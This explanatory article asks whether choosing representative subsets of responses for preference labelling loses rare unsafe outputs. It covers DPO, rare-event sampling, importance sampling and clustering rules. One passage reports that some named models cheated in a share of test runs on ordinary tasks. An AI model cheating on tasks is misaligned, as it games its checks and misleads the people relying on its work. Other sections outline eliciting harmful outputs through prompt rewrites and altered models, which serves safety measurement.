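# Does selecting a representative subset of responses for preference labelling discard rare unsafe behaviours?

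## Why responses are selected for labelling, and why rare ones matter

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline to help with dangerous requests. Much of this later training relies on preference labels, which are judgements by a person or another model that one response to a prompt is better than another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that these labels are appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

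Developers can't label every response a model writes, so they have to choose which ones to label. A natural choice is a representative subset, a selection meant to stand for all the rest. But this subset may include few or no responses that are both rare and harmful.

### How preference labels train a model

Training starts with a prompt, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine. The model writes two responses, a labeller picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt with the preferred and rejected responses. After many repetitions, the developer has a dataset of comparisons but still needs a way to use them to score responses that nobody has compared.

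The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward, *r*, and that the chance of response A beating response B is the logistic function (written σ) of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the better response wins about 73% of comparisons, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these win rates, so comparisons show only which response is better, not whether either is good. If both responses recommend a dangerous dose, the labeller still chooses one of them. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect.

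From here developers take one of two routes. On the older route they train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores the two equally, and 3.05 when it scores the chosen response 3 points below. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

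Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the drift penalty has a known form, and Rafailov and colleagues turned that form around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The reward of response *y* becomes β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, which leaves a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

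$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference copy as the baseline. Either way, the labelled pairs are the only direct evidence of what people prefer.

### Why developers label only a subset

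In the simplest version of this process, the model writes two responses per prompt and someone labels the pair. Many current methods generate more responses than they label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. At each step, the current model writes several candidate responses to every prompt in a batch. A selection rule picks a fixed number of pairs from the candidates, a judge labels those pairs, and a DPO update changes the model before the next step. The candidates are "on-policy", which means that they come from the current version of the model being trained. The pool is all the responses available before any labelling, and the label budget is the number that the developer can afford to label.

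Labelling every pair of responses quickly uses up the budget. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 possible pairs, so 10,000 prompts give 80,000 responses and 280,000 pairs. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about 1 dollar or more, sometimes above 10 dollars per prompt. At 1 dollar per label, having people label every pair in this fairly small pool would cost 280,000 dollars. AI labels cost less than a cent each, or under 2,800 dollars in total, but Lambert warns that they have systematic biases and finds that they have not fully replaced human ones. Labels also become outdated as training changes the model's way of writing. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

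Many responses in the pool are near-repeats, so there would be reason to select even if labels were cheap. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. It converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of similar texts, and measured how similar the responses to each query were. In 79% of cases the average similarity was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing which responses to train on, gives near-duplicates and the computation needed to train on every response as reasons for selecting a few.

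The 0.8 figure overstates the repetition somewhat. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of response pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also pass 0.8. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. The same-prompt pairs in the original work still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs, so some excess similarity remained.

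For one prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Another 23 comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven responses, and together they appeared in 45, or 6% of the pool. Most of these 45 responses came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once, so rare comparisons could well make up a smaller share of a pool from a single model. A developer who labelled all 750 responses would label about 600 that mention a river. Labelling a selected subset would save some of that repeated work, but it risks leaving out some of the rare comparisons.

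Whether the 6% survive selection depends on the meaning of "representative". Usually it means that the subset keeps responses in proportion to how common they are, as an opinion poll tries to do with voters. A proportional subset of 50 metaphors would hold about 40 responses with a river and about three from the tail, so most of the 23 unusual comparisons would be missing. Others use the word for coverage. Gupta and colleagues, for example, mean one response from each cluster of similar responses, whatever the cluster's size. Work on coresets, which are small and usually weighted subsets, instead requires a provable guarantee that the total loss on the subset is close to the total loss on the full data. A subset can be representative in one of these senses but not the others.

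### What a rare output amounts to in use

Nobody would miss an unusual metaphor about time. A rare harmful response is different, mainly because of the scale at which people use these systems. In July 2025 ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to OpenAI (2025). If one response in a million contains some harmful behaviour, the daily number of cases is

$$2{,}500{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}500$$

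which comes to more than 900,000 a year. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start from the same figures to argue that developers should measure such behaviours and not only typical ones. The true number of messages is probably higher by now. OpenAI reported over half a billion users alongside the 2.5 billion figure, and OpenAI has since reported more than one billion.

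A developer who reads 10,000 responses from the same model during development has a 99% chance of seeing no case of the behaviour, even though it occurs daily after release.

The 2,500 cases would not be a problem if they were clumsy rhymes, but they would be very serious if they were advice to take a fatal dose. Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of prompt. Suppose a model fails only on a kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000, and gives a bad response to 1% of those prompts. The overall rate is again one in a million, but the failure is not especially rare for the people who send those prompts.

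### What the labels are for

Whether a selection is good depends on what the developer wants from the labels. The most common aim is to learn typical preferences about an answer's length, tone and directness. A second is to train the model to avoid rare harms. A third is to measure how often a harm occurs, perhaps to decide whether the model is fit for release.

Suppose a pool of 100,000 responses includes 100 that give dangerous medical advice, and the developer has the budget to label 1,000, each compared with another response to the same prompt. If the developer picks the 1,000 at random, the labels will be good training data for typical preferences. But on average only one of the 100 dangerous responses will be labelled, and there is a 37% chance that none will be, which leaves almost nothing to train against. The sample's estimate of how often dangerous responses occur is correct on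 average but very coarse, because the developer will most likely find zero, one or two cases and estimate a rate of 0%, 0.1% or 0.2%.

Now suppose that a safety classifier can flag all 100 dangerous responses, and the developer labels those plus 900 others chosen at random. The labels still capture typical preferences almost as well, and the developer has 100 examples of the harm to train against instead of one. But dangerous advice now makes up 10% of the labelled set, a hundred times its share of the pool, so its rate in the labels is a badly wrong estimate of its rate in the pool. The developer can correct for this only if they record how likely each response was to be selected.

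A preference label records only which of two responses is better, so a developer who wants to count harms needs a separate judgement of whether each response is harmful. Counting rare harms also takes many responses. Liu and colleagues estimate that direct sampling may need around a million responses to measure how often a behaviour occurs if its rate is one in 100,000.

### Where a rare behaviour can get lost

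A harmful behaviour that users will eventually meet can drop out of training at four points.

The model may never produce a rare unsafe behaviour while the developer is generating the pool. If the behaviour occurs in one in a million responses, a pool of 80,000 has about an 8% chance of containing at least one case. A selection rule can only choose from responses in the pool.

Even if the pool contains the behaviour, the selection rule may pass over it. Training may still affect the behaviour, because a reward model scores every response it receives and may apply what it has learned from similar ones. But training can also make the behaviour more likely. Lambert describes a known weakness of DPO, in which training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and lowers the rejected one more. Some researchers think the lost probability moves to responses that appear nowhere in the data,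 which would include any that the selection left out. The size of this effect in practice is not well known.

A selected response can still receive the wrong label. Labellers tend to favour answers that are long, agree with the user or open well, and a harmful response can do all three. If the harmful response is wrongly preferred, the label trains the model towards the harm. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. When only three labelled pairs show a rare harm, one careless human mistake makes a third of those labels wrong, and an AI judge that is bad at recognising that type of harm is likely to get all three wrong.

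Finally, a correctly labelled pair may count for too little in training. The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both average over pairs with equal weight, so five pairs in a dataset of 10,000 supply 0.05% of the terms. DPO partly corrects for this. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair's contribution to the gradient is scaled by a factor between 0 and 1, which is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The factor starts at one half for every pair and falls to about 0.02 once the model's implied reward for the chosen response is 4 points above that for the rejected one. Rare pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore gain influence relative to common pairs it has already learned. This takes time, however, and most developers train reward models, which show a similar effect, for a single pass through the data.

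Selection differs from the other three because the developer already has the harmful response and discards it to save money. Does a subset chosen to represent the pool leave out the pool's rare harmful responses? If so, how much more often should developers select those responses, and how much should each one count in training?

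## Generating a pool in which rare outputs appear

A selection rule can only choose from the responses in the pool, so the developer first needs to know how many to generate for rare ones to appear, and what to do when generating that many is impractical.

### How many responses it takes

Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability *p* each time it answers a particular prompt. Each response lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*. If the developer samples *N* responses independently, all of them lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one case is

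$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

For a 95% chance, *N* has to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

The security company Gray Swan publishes its safety tests of AI models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In those tests, as of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its runs on ordinary tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The table applies the formula to these rates and two lower ones, treating each run as one response. It uses a pool of 32 responses per prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did for AMPO.

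| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of at least one case in 32 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon, cheating) | 93% | 36 |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating) | 23% | 373 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.003% | about 3 million |

The 0.8% is an average over 25 test scenarios, but the formula requires the rate for a single prompt. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, the average would still be 0.8%. But 32 runs of a randomly chosen scenario would have only a 4% chance of including any cheating. The more unevenly a behaviour is spread over prompts, the more the average rate overstates the chance of finding it on a randomly chosen prompt.

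A pool that covers many prompts is more likely to contain a rare behaviour. With 10,000 prompts and 32 responses to each, a behaviour that occurs in one response in 10,000 overall will appear about 32 times. However, if all the cases come from one narrow kind of prompt, only the responses to those prompts count towards *N*, and a pool with no such prompts will not contain the behaviour. One case is also very little to train on, and at a rate of one in 10,000, collecting 100 cases takes about a million responses.

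### Sampling the same request many times

Developers often test a model by giving it each harmful request once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this misses. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any of the wording that people use to get round safety training.

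Each model first generated one "greedy" response to each request, always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). It then generated 10,000 more responses to the same request, picking each token at random according to its probability. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

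| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B was the safest model under both greedy decoding and repeated sampling. Its greedy response was harmful for only one request, but it gave at least one harmful response to 56 requests when sampled 10,000 times on each. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it did so for more requests.

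The judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm among their 10,000 responses. But even if every case found for Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, the judge's error rate on that model would be only about one in 50,000. If the judge errs about as often on the other models, false alarms could explain at most 18 percentage points of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

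All five models are small by current standards. The percentages are the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 responses was harmful. If only one was harmful, a pool of 32 responses would almost never include it. In a smaller test with 100 responses to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests, Phi-4 to 5% and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%.

### Rewording the prompts

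Rewording a request can make rare harmful responses appear in a much smaller pool than sampling the original wording repeatedly. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, none of them designed as an attack. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. By the pool-size formula, a 95% chance of at least one harmful response would take about 23 million responses to the original, but only 10 to the rewrite.

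The 28% is probably somewhat too high because it's the highest of 25 estimates, but fresh samples confirmed the general pattern. In the test with 100 responses per request, switching to the worst rewrite raised the share of requests with a harmful response from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Suppose a developer can generate 800 responses to one request. Generating 32 responses to each of 25 wordings of the request will often produce more harmful responses than generating all 800 from a single wording. The responses stay fully on-policy because the unaltered model writes every one, but the mix of prompts changes. If the developer keeps the wordings that most often produce harmful responses, those responses become more common in the pool than in real use, so the pool can no longer be used to estimate how often users would encounter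 them.

### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in any practical number of ordinary samples. In an early study of such behaviours, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a model output one particular token. They used very small models with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To establish them, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type through each model. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

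One group of methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated into its tail. The other group used importance sampling, which draws from a substitute distribution that produces the rare output more often and then corrects for the substitution. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it can produce an estimate even when nobody can find an example. An estimate without an example is a drawback when building a pool, because labellers have nothing to label.

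Wu and Hilton varied the input, but the same idea works for the varied responses to a single prompt. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model writes response *x*. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is harmful and 0 if not. The overall rate of harm, μ, is the sum of *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible responses. Now take a proposal distribution *q*, such as an altered copy of the model that fails more often. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

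$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))*h*(*x*) over responses drawn from *q*. To estimate it, the developer can draw *N* responses from the altered model, give each the importance weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), add up the weights of the harmful ones and divide by *N*. Any single estimate may be too high or too low, but the method is unbiased, meaning that the estimates average out to μ over many repetitions. This requires only that *q* give some probability to every harmful response that the original model could write.

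Suppose the original model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 responses and the altered model gives it in 20% of responses. Suppose also that every dangerous response is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, so each has a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 responses from the altered model will be dangerous. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. Five hundred responses from the original model would most likely contain no dangerous advice.

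The best possible proposal is the original model restricted to its harmful responses, *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*)/μ. Every draw is then harmful and has a weight of exactly μ, so a single draw gives the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ. But it does show what to aim for. A good altered model fails often and keeps its harmful responses in the same proportions as the original's. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance of the estimate in a form that separates these two aims:

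$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1 - r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here *r* is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful, and χ² measures how much the relative frequencies of its harmful responses differ from the original model's. χ² is zero when every harmful response becomes more likely by the same factor. In the medical example *r* is 0.2 and χ² is 0, so 500 responses give a typical error of about 9% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million responses, 2,500 times as many, for the same error.

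Savings in practice are far smaller. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size for measuring how often two models made up facts or flattered the user, with the largest advantage where the behaviour was rarest.

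The ideal saving can't be achieved, mainly because the weights are uneven. The weight of a whole response is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences build up. If the altered model makes each token of a 200-token response just 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. A stronger alteration produces harmful responses more often, but it also moves the altered model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore tested many settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that best approximated the ideal proposal.

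The figure of 10 to 20 counts only the samples behind each estimate and leaves out the work of choosing the altered model. It also relies on a benchmark of 10,000 ordinary samples, which is unreliable at low rates. For a request with a true rate of one in 10,000, those samples contain no case 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left requests with no cases out of the comparison, so for the remaining requests at that rate, the benchmark averages about 1.6 times the true value.

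For still rarer events, the reduction in computation can be much larger. Yang and colleagues trained altered copies of small models and tested them on simple events whose true probabilities they could check. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method needed on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. With 128 samples on the older model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. A developer could use such an estimate to judge whether a failure's probability is closer to one in a hundred million or one in a hundred thousand, but not whether it has doubled.

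The developer gives up on-policy data, and the altered model may phrase harmful advice in ways that the original almost never would. Importance weights correct the estimated rate for this, but they don't change the text, so a labeller who compares two such responses may be judging a mistake that the original model hardly ever makes. The developer should at least store each weight, because it shows how likely the original model was to write that response and can be used in training.

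### Mixing in the original model

A very large weight can ruin an estimate. It occurs when the original model would write a harmful response fairly often but the altered model hardly ever does. One remedy, called defensive mixing, is to draw a fixed share λ of responses from the original model and the rest from the altered one. The probability of drawing *x* is then

$$m(x) = (1 - \lambda)\,q(x) + \lambda\,p(x)$$

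The mixture probability *m*(*x*) is at least λ*p*(*x*), so the weight *p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*) is at most 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10. In the worst case, the estimate is roughly as precise as one based only on the tenth of the samples that came from the original model. The mixture also adds some ordinary on-policy responses to the pool.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used defensive mixing to measure how often models fail at school mathematics problems. They varied the names and numbers in the problems and learned which combinations caused most of the errors, so they sampled prompts rather than responses. Mixing shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave broadly similar savings. The largest saving was 156-fold, for one type of problem where nearly all the failures shared a few values. In most of the other tests the saving was less than 10-fold, and in some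 there was almost none.

The cap depends on whether the two models are mixed at every token or one model is chosen for the whole response. Angell and colleagues mix them at every token. This limits each token's weight to 1/λ, but the token weights multiply. With λ = 0.1, the limit for a 100-token response is 10^100, which is too high to be useful. Token-by-token mixing does keep the estimate unbiased, because the altered model can produce anything the original can. A developer who wants a useful cap has to choose one model for each response.

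### When the altered model misses a kind of harm

Importance sampling can also go wrong without visible signs. Suppose the original model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 responses, with half of those responses recommending an excessive dose and half a dangerous combination of drugs. The altered model, meanwhile, recommends excessive doses in 20% of its responses but dangerous combinations in only one in a million.

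A developer who draws 500 responses from it will see about 100 excessive doses and almost certainly no dangerous combinations. The estimate will be about one in 20,000, half the true rate, and nearly every repetition will give a similar result. In about one in 2,000 repetitions, a dangerous combination will appear with a weight of 50 and raise the estimate to 10%, 1,000 times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, because these rare large overestimates balance the frequent small underestimates, but a developer who runs the procedure only once will almost certainly underestimate the rate by half.

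Defensive mixing helps only a little here. With λ = 0.1, it lowers the weight of a dangerous combination from 50 to about 8.5, but 500 responses still have only a 0.3% chance of containing one. Yang and colleagues stress that a developer can't use the observed weights to prove that the proposal covers every route to the harm, because any missing route has no weights to observe. They found the same problem with their own measure of unevenness, which looked small in most batches when the true value was large.

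One cause is that many methods for building altered models start from examples of the behaviour, which the developer must already have. Yang and colleagues point out that finding those examples can itself be a rare-event problem. A model altered using known examples is likely to produce more of what the developer already knew about.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of later widening the definition of harm. They used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and defined a story as toxic if a classifier scored it at 5 or more. They then lowered the threshold in steps to 3, reusing the existing responses. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate within about 3% of the true rate under the original definition, but 58% too low under the widest. Lowering a threshold isn't the same as adding a new category of harm, and the model was tiny. Still, the direction of the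 error matches the theory, which says that an ideal proposal distribution for the old definition gives zero probability to anything that only the new definition counts as harmful.

A pool has the same problem as the estimate. In the medical example, it would contain many responses with excessive doses but none with dangerous combinations, and no selection rule could add the missing responses.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

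Weighted ensemble sampling avoids an altered model. It began as a method for simulating molecules, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. The original model writes every token, but the developer stops it at intervals and moves effort towards the unfinished responses that look most likely to turn harmful. It works as follows:

1. Start with *N* empty responses, each with a weight of 1/*N*.
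2. Extend. The original model adds the next stretch of tokens to every response. The weights stay the same.
3. Bin. Group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. Early on, Liu and colleagues group them by the model's internal representations, because a few words of text reveal little. Later they use a harm score.
4. Resample. Give each bin that contains any responses about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing responses from that bin at random, in proportion to their weights, and allow repeats. Then share the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
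5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are nearly complete, then extend them to the end without resampling. The estimated rate of harm is the total weight of the harmful ones.

Suppose there are eight unfinished responses, each with a weight of 1/8. Seven look harmless and go in one bin, and one looks like it might become harmful and goes in another. Resampling leaves four responses in each bin and keeps the bin's total weight the same, so the harmless-looking responses now weigh 7/32 each and the four copies of the suspicious one weigh 1/32 each. The model then continues the suspicious opening in four different ways instead of one. If one of those four turns out to be harmful and no other response does, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 1/32.

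The copying doesn't bias the estimate. In a bin with total weight *W* and *n* places, a response with weight *w* receives *n* × *w*/*W* copies on average. Each copy has a weight of *W*/*n*, so their total weight averages *w*. This holds however the developer chooses the bins, although bad bins make the estimate noisier.

On one story prompt, the original model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With a budget of 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would find at least one toxic story only about 16% of the time. With the same budget, the best listed version of Liu and colleagues' method found at least one in about 97% of runs, and 77% of its finished stories were toxic. The gain in estimating the rate of toxic stories was much smaller, at about twice the efficiency of ordinary sampling, and the typical error in a single run was still larger than the rate itself. A version that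 binned only by the harm score was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

The two results differ partly because of the copying. Thousands of toxic stories may come from a few openings, so they contain less independent information than the same number of separately written stories. A pool of such stories would contain many near-repeats, and labelling them all would waste much of the label budget.

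The method produced fewer extra harmful responses from larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61% of its responses to a request about illegal goods were harmful, compared with 0.25% under ordinary sampling. On a request involving hate and harassment, 2.33% were harmful, fewer than the 3.79% under ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues' method did worse than weighted ensemble sampling in this comparison, but Liu and colleagues may not have tuned it well, because its altered model also produced harm less often than the original on the hate and harassment request.

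Weighted ensemble sampling did better when the definition of harm was widened by lowering the threshold to 3. The versions that used internal representations then estimated the rate of harm to within about 2% of the true value. The method keeps harmless-looking responses in the pool with their proper weights, so it can still count some of the responses that the old definition missed.

It also stays closer to on-policy than an altered model does, because the original model wrote every token of every response. But the collection is not an ordinary sample, because harmful responses are overrepresented and many responses share an opening. A developer will overestimate how common harmful responses are if they ignore the weights, and will be too confident in the result if they treat the responses as independent.

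### Writing unsafe responses on purpose

A developer who only wants examples to train against, and doesn't need to estimate how often unsafe responses occur, can have a model write them deliberately and pair each with a safe response to the same prompt. NVIDIA did this when it built safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano. The developer then controls the number of examples. If a harm appears 100 times in a million ordinary samples, the developer can get as many examples by generating only 100 responses deliberately.

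The responses from this method are the furthest from on-policy, because they may come from another model, or from the same model under instructions that no user would give. The developer has no record of how likely each response was, so they can't calculate importance weights or use the pool to estimate how often the harm actually occurs. The responses also cover only the harms that somebody thought of, which is a limitation of using altered models too.

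Deliberately unsafe responses may also be too easy to recognise. If they are cruder than the model's own failures, or differ in style from the safe responses beside them, a reward model can learn to penalise the style and still give a high score to a politely worded recommendation of a dangerous dose. A DPO update could likewise mainly reduce the probability of text that the model was already unlikely to produce. One check is to compare the probability that the current model assigns to each deliberately unsafe response with the probabilities of its own responses of similar length. If the deliberately unsafe responses are far less likely, they poorly represent the failures that users would meet.

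A developer can combine these sources, using ordinary responses for most of the pool and the others to cover known harms. Each response then needs a record of its source and, if it has one, its weight. Without that record, 100 deliberately included harmful responses in a pool of 100,000 could be mistaken for evidence that the model fails once in a thousand responses.

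## How different selection rules treat a small group of responses

If the pool contains a few harmful responses, whether the developer labels any of them depends on the selection rule. Given the same pool, some widely used rules select harmful responses and others select none.

### An example pool

Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses to one question about a painkiller. In the embedding, 996 of them fall into four ordinary groups of 249, with a distance of 2 between any two of these groups. The other four responses recommend a dangerous dose and form a fifth group, at a distance of 10 from all the others. Responses within a group are near-repeats, so the distance between them is zero. The developer can select only four responses, each of which a labeller will compare with another response to the question. Since there are five groups, at least one will have no response selected.

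### Random selection, k-medoids and k-means

Random selection gives every response the same chance. The probability that all four picks miss the harmful group is

$$\frac{996}{1000} \times \frac{995}{999} \times \frac{994}{998} \times \frac{993}{997} \approx 0.984$$

so the developer catches a harmful response about 1.6% of the time. Only the size of the group matters here, and moving it farther away would change nothing.

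K-medoids picks the *k* responses that make the summed distance from every response to its nearest pick as small as possible:

$$\min_{|S| = k} \; \sum_{i} \min_{j \in S} d(i, j)$$

Here *S* is the selection and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between responses *i* and *j*. The picks are always real responses, and *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (2020) notes that the rule works with any measure of distance. If the developer takes one response from each ordinary group, only the four harmful responses are away from a pick, and the total distance is 4 × 10 = 40. Swapping one of those picks for a harmful response leaves 249 ordinary responses at a distance of 2, which raises the total to 498. K-medoids therefore drops the harmful group every time, whereas random selection occasionally catches it.

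The developer can change this by making each harmful response count as *w* responses. The penalty for dropping the group is then 40*w*, which exceeds 498 once *w* is above 12.45. One version of AMPO, by Gupta and colleagues, weights k-medoids towards low-reward responses. But with rewards from 0 to 1, its formula lets one response count at most about 2.7 times as much as another, far below the threshold here.

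Some evidence suggests that the same behaviour occurs on real data. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used several rules to choose images for labelling and found k-medoids ineffective. They thought this was because it fails to sample the tails of the data, though they didn't test that explanation separately. *DisC Diversity* (2012) compared rules on a small two-dimensional dataset, where k-medoids chose only central points and left out outliers.

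K-means is a similar method that divides the pool into *k* clusters, and the developer then picks one response from each. K-means minimises the total squared distance between each response and the average of its cluster, which needn't be a real response. Merging two tight groups of sizes *a* and *b* at distance *d* adds *ab*/(*a* + *b*) × *d*² to this total. In the example, merging the harmful group with an ordinary one adds about 394, and merging two ordinary groups adds 498. The best clustering therefore puts the four harmful responses in a cluster with 249 ordinary ones. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls this the "uniform effect", the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size when the true groups are very unequal.

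The margin is much narrower than for k-medoids because squaring gives large distances more weight. The result also depends on where the algorithm starts. The common k-means++ method is more likely to choose starting points far from those already chosen. In the example, about 48% of runs would start with a centre on the harmful group and keep it there. But a developer who runs the algorithm several times and keeps the result with the lowest total squared distance will usually end up with the merged cluster.

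Whether a harmful response is selected depends on how the developer picks from that cluster. The response nearest the cluster's average is ordinary, and a random pick is harmful 1.6% of the time. Another version of AMPO takes the lowest-rated response in each cluster, which selects a harmful one only if the reward model already rates it below all 249 ordinary responses. If the ordinary ratings are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of 249 is typically almost three standard deviations below their average, so a harmful response with a slightly poor rating would not be low enough to be selected.

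Using more clusters helps keep small groups represented. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) describes a dataset with three groups of unequal size, where k-means with three clusters failed to separate the small groups. With six clusters, it separated them and split the large group into four. In the example, one extra place in the subset would keep the harmful group represented under both k-medoids and k-means.

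Some software can undo this gain. FAISS, a library for searching and clustering embeddings, includes a fast version of k-means that regularly removes any cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of points and uses the freed centre to split a large cluster. With 1,000 responses in five clusters, the average is 200, so a cluster of four falls below the limit of 20. In *Small Is Not Dead*, Weiss (2026) tested the rule on 20 groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80. The starting centres covered all three distant groups, but the rule removed all three in each of ten runs. When Weiss changed the rule to remove a small cluster only if its centre was also close to another centre, all three survived every time.

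### K-centre and summed distance

K-centre minimises the largest distance from any response to its nearest pick:

$$\min_{|S| = k} \; \max_{i} \min_{j \in S} d(i, j)$$

K-centre selection minimises the largest distance between any response and its nearest selected response. That distance is 10 with one pick from each ordinary group, and 2 with one harmful pick and three ordinary ones. K-centre therefore picks a harmful response, and would do so even if there were only one.

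Finding the best selection is impractical for a large pool, so developers normally use a shortcut called farthest-first. They start with any response, then repeatedly add the one farthest from its nearest pick. In the example, if the first pick is an ordinary response, the second is harmful and the last two come from other ordinary groups. Sener and Savarese note that, under this shortcut, the largest distance from any response to its nearest pick is never more than twice the best possible. In their image tests, k-centre selection led to more accurate classifiers than random selection or k-medoids.

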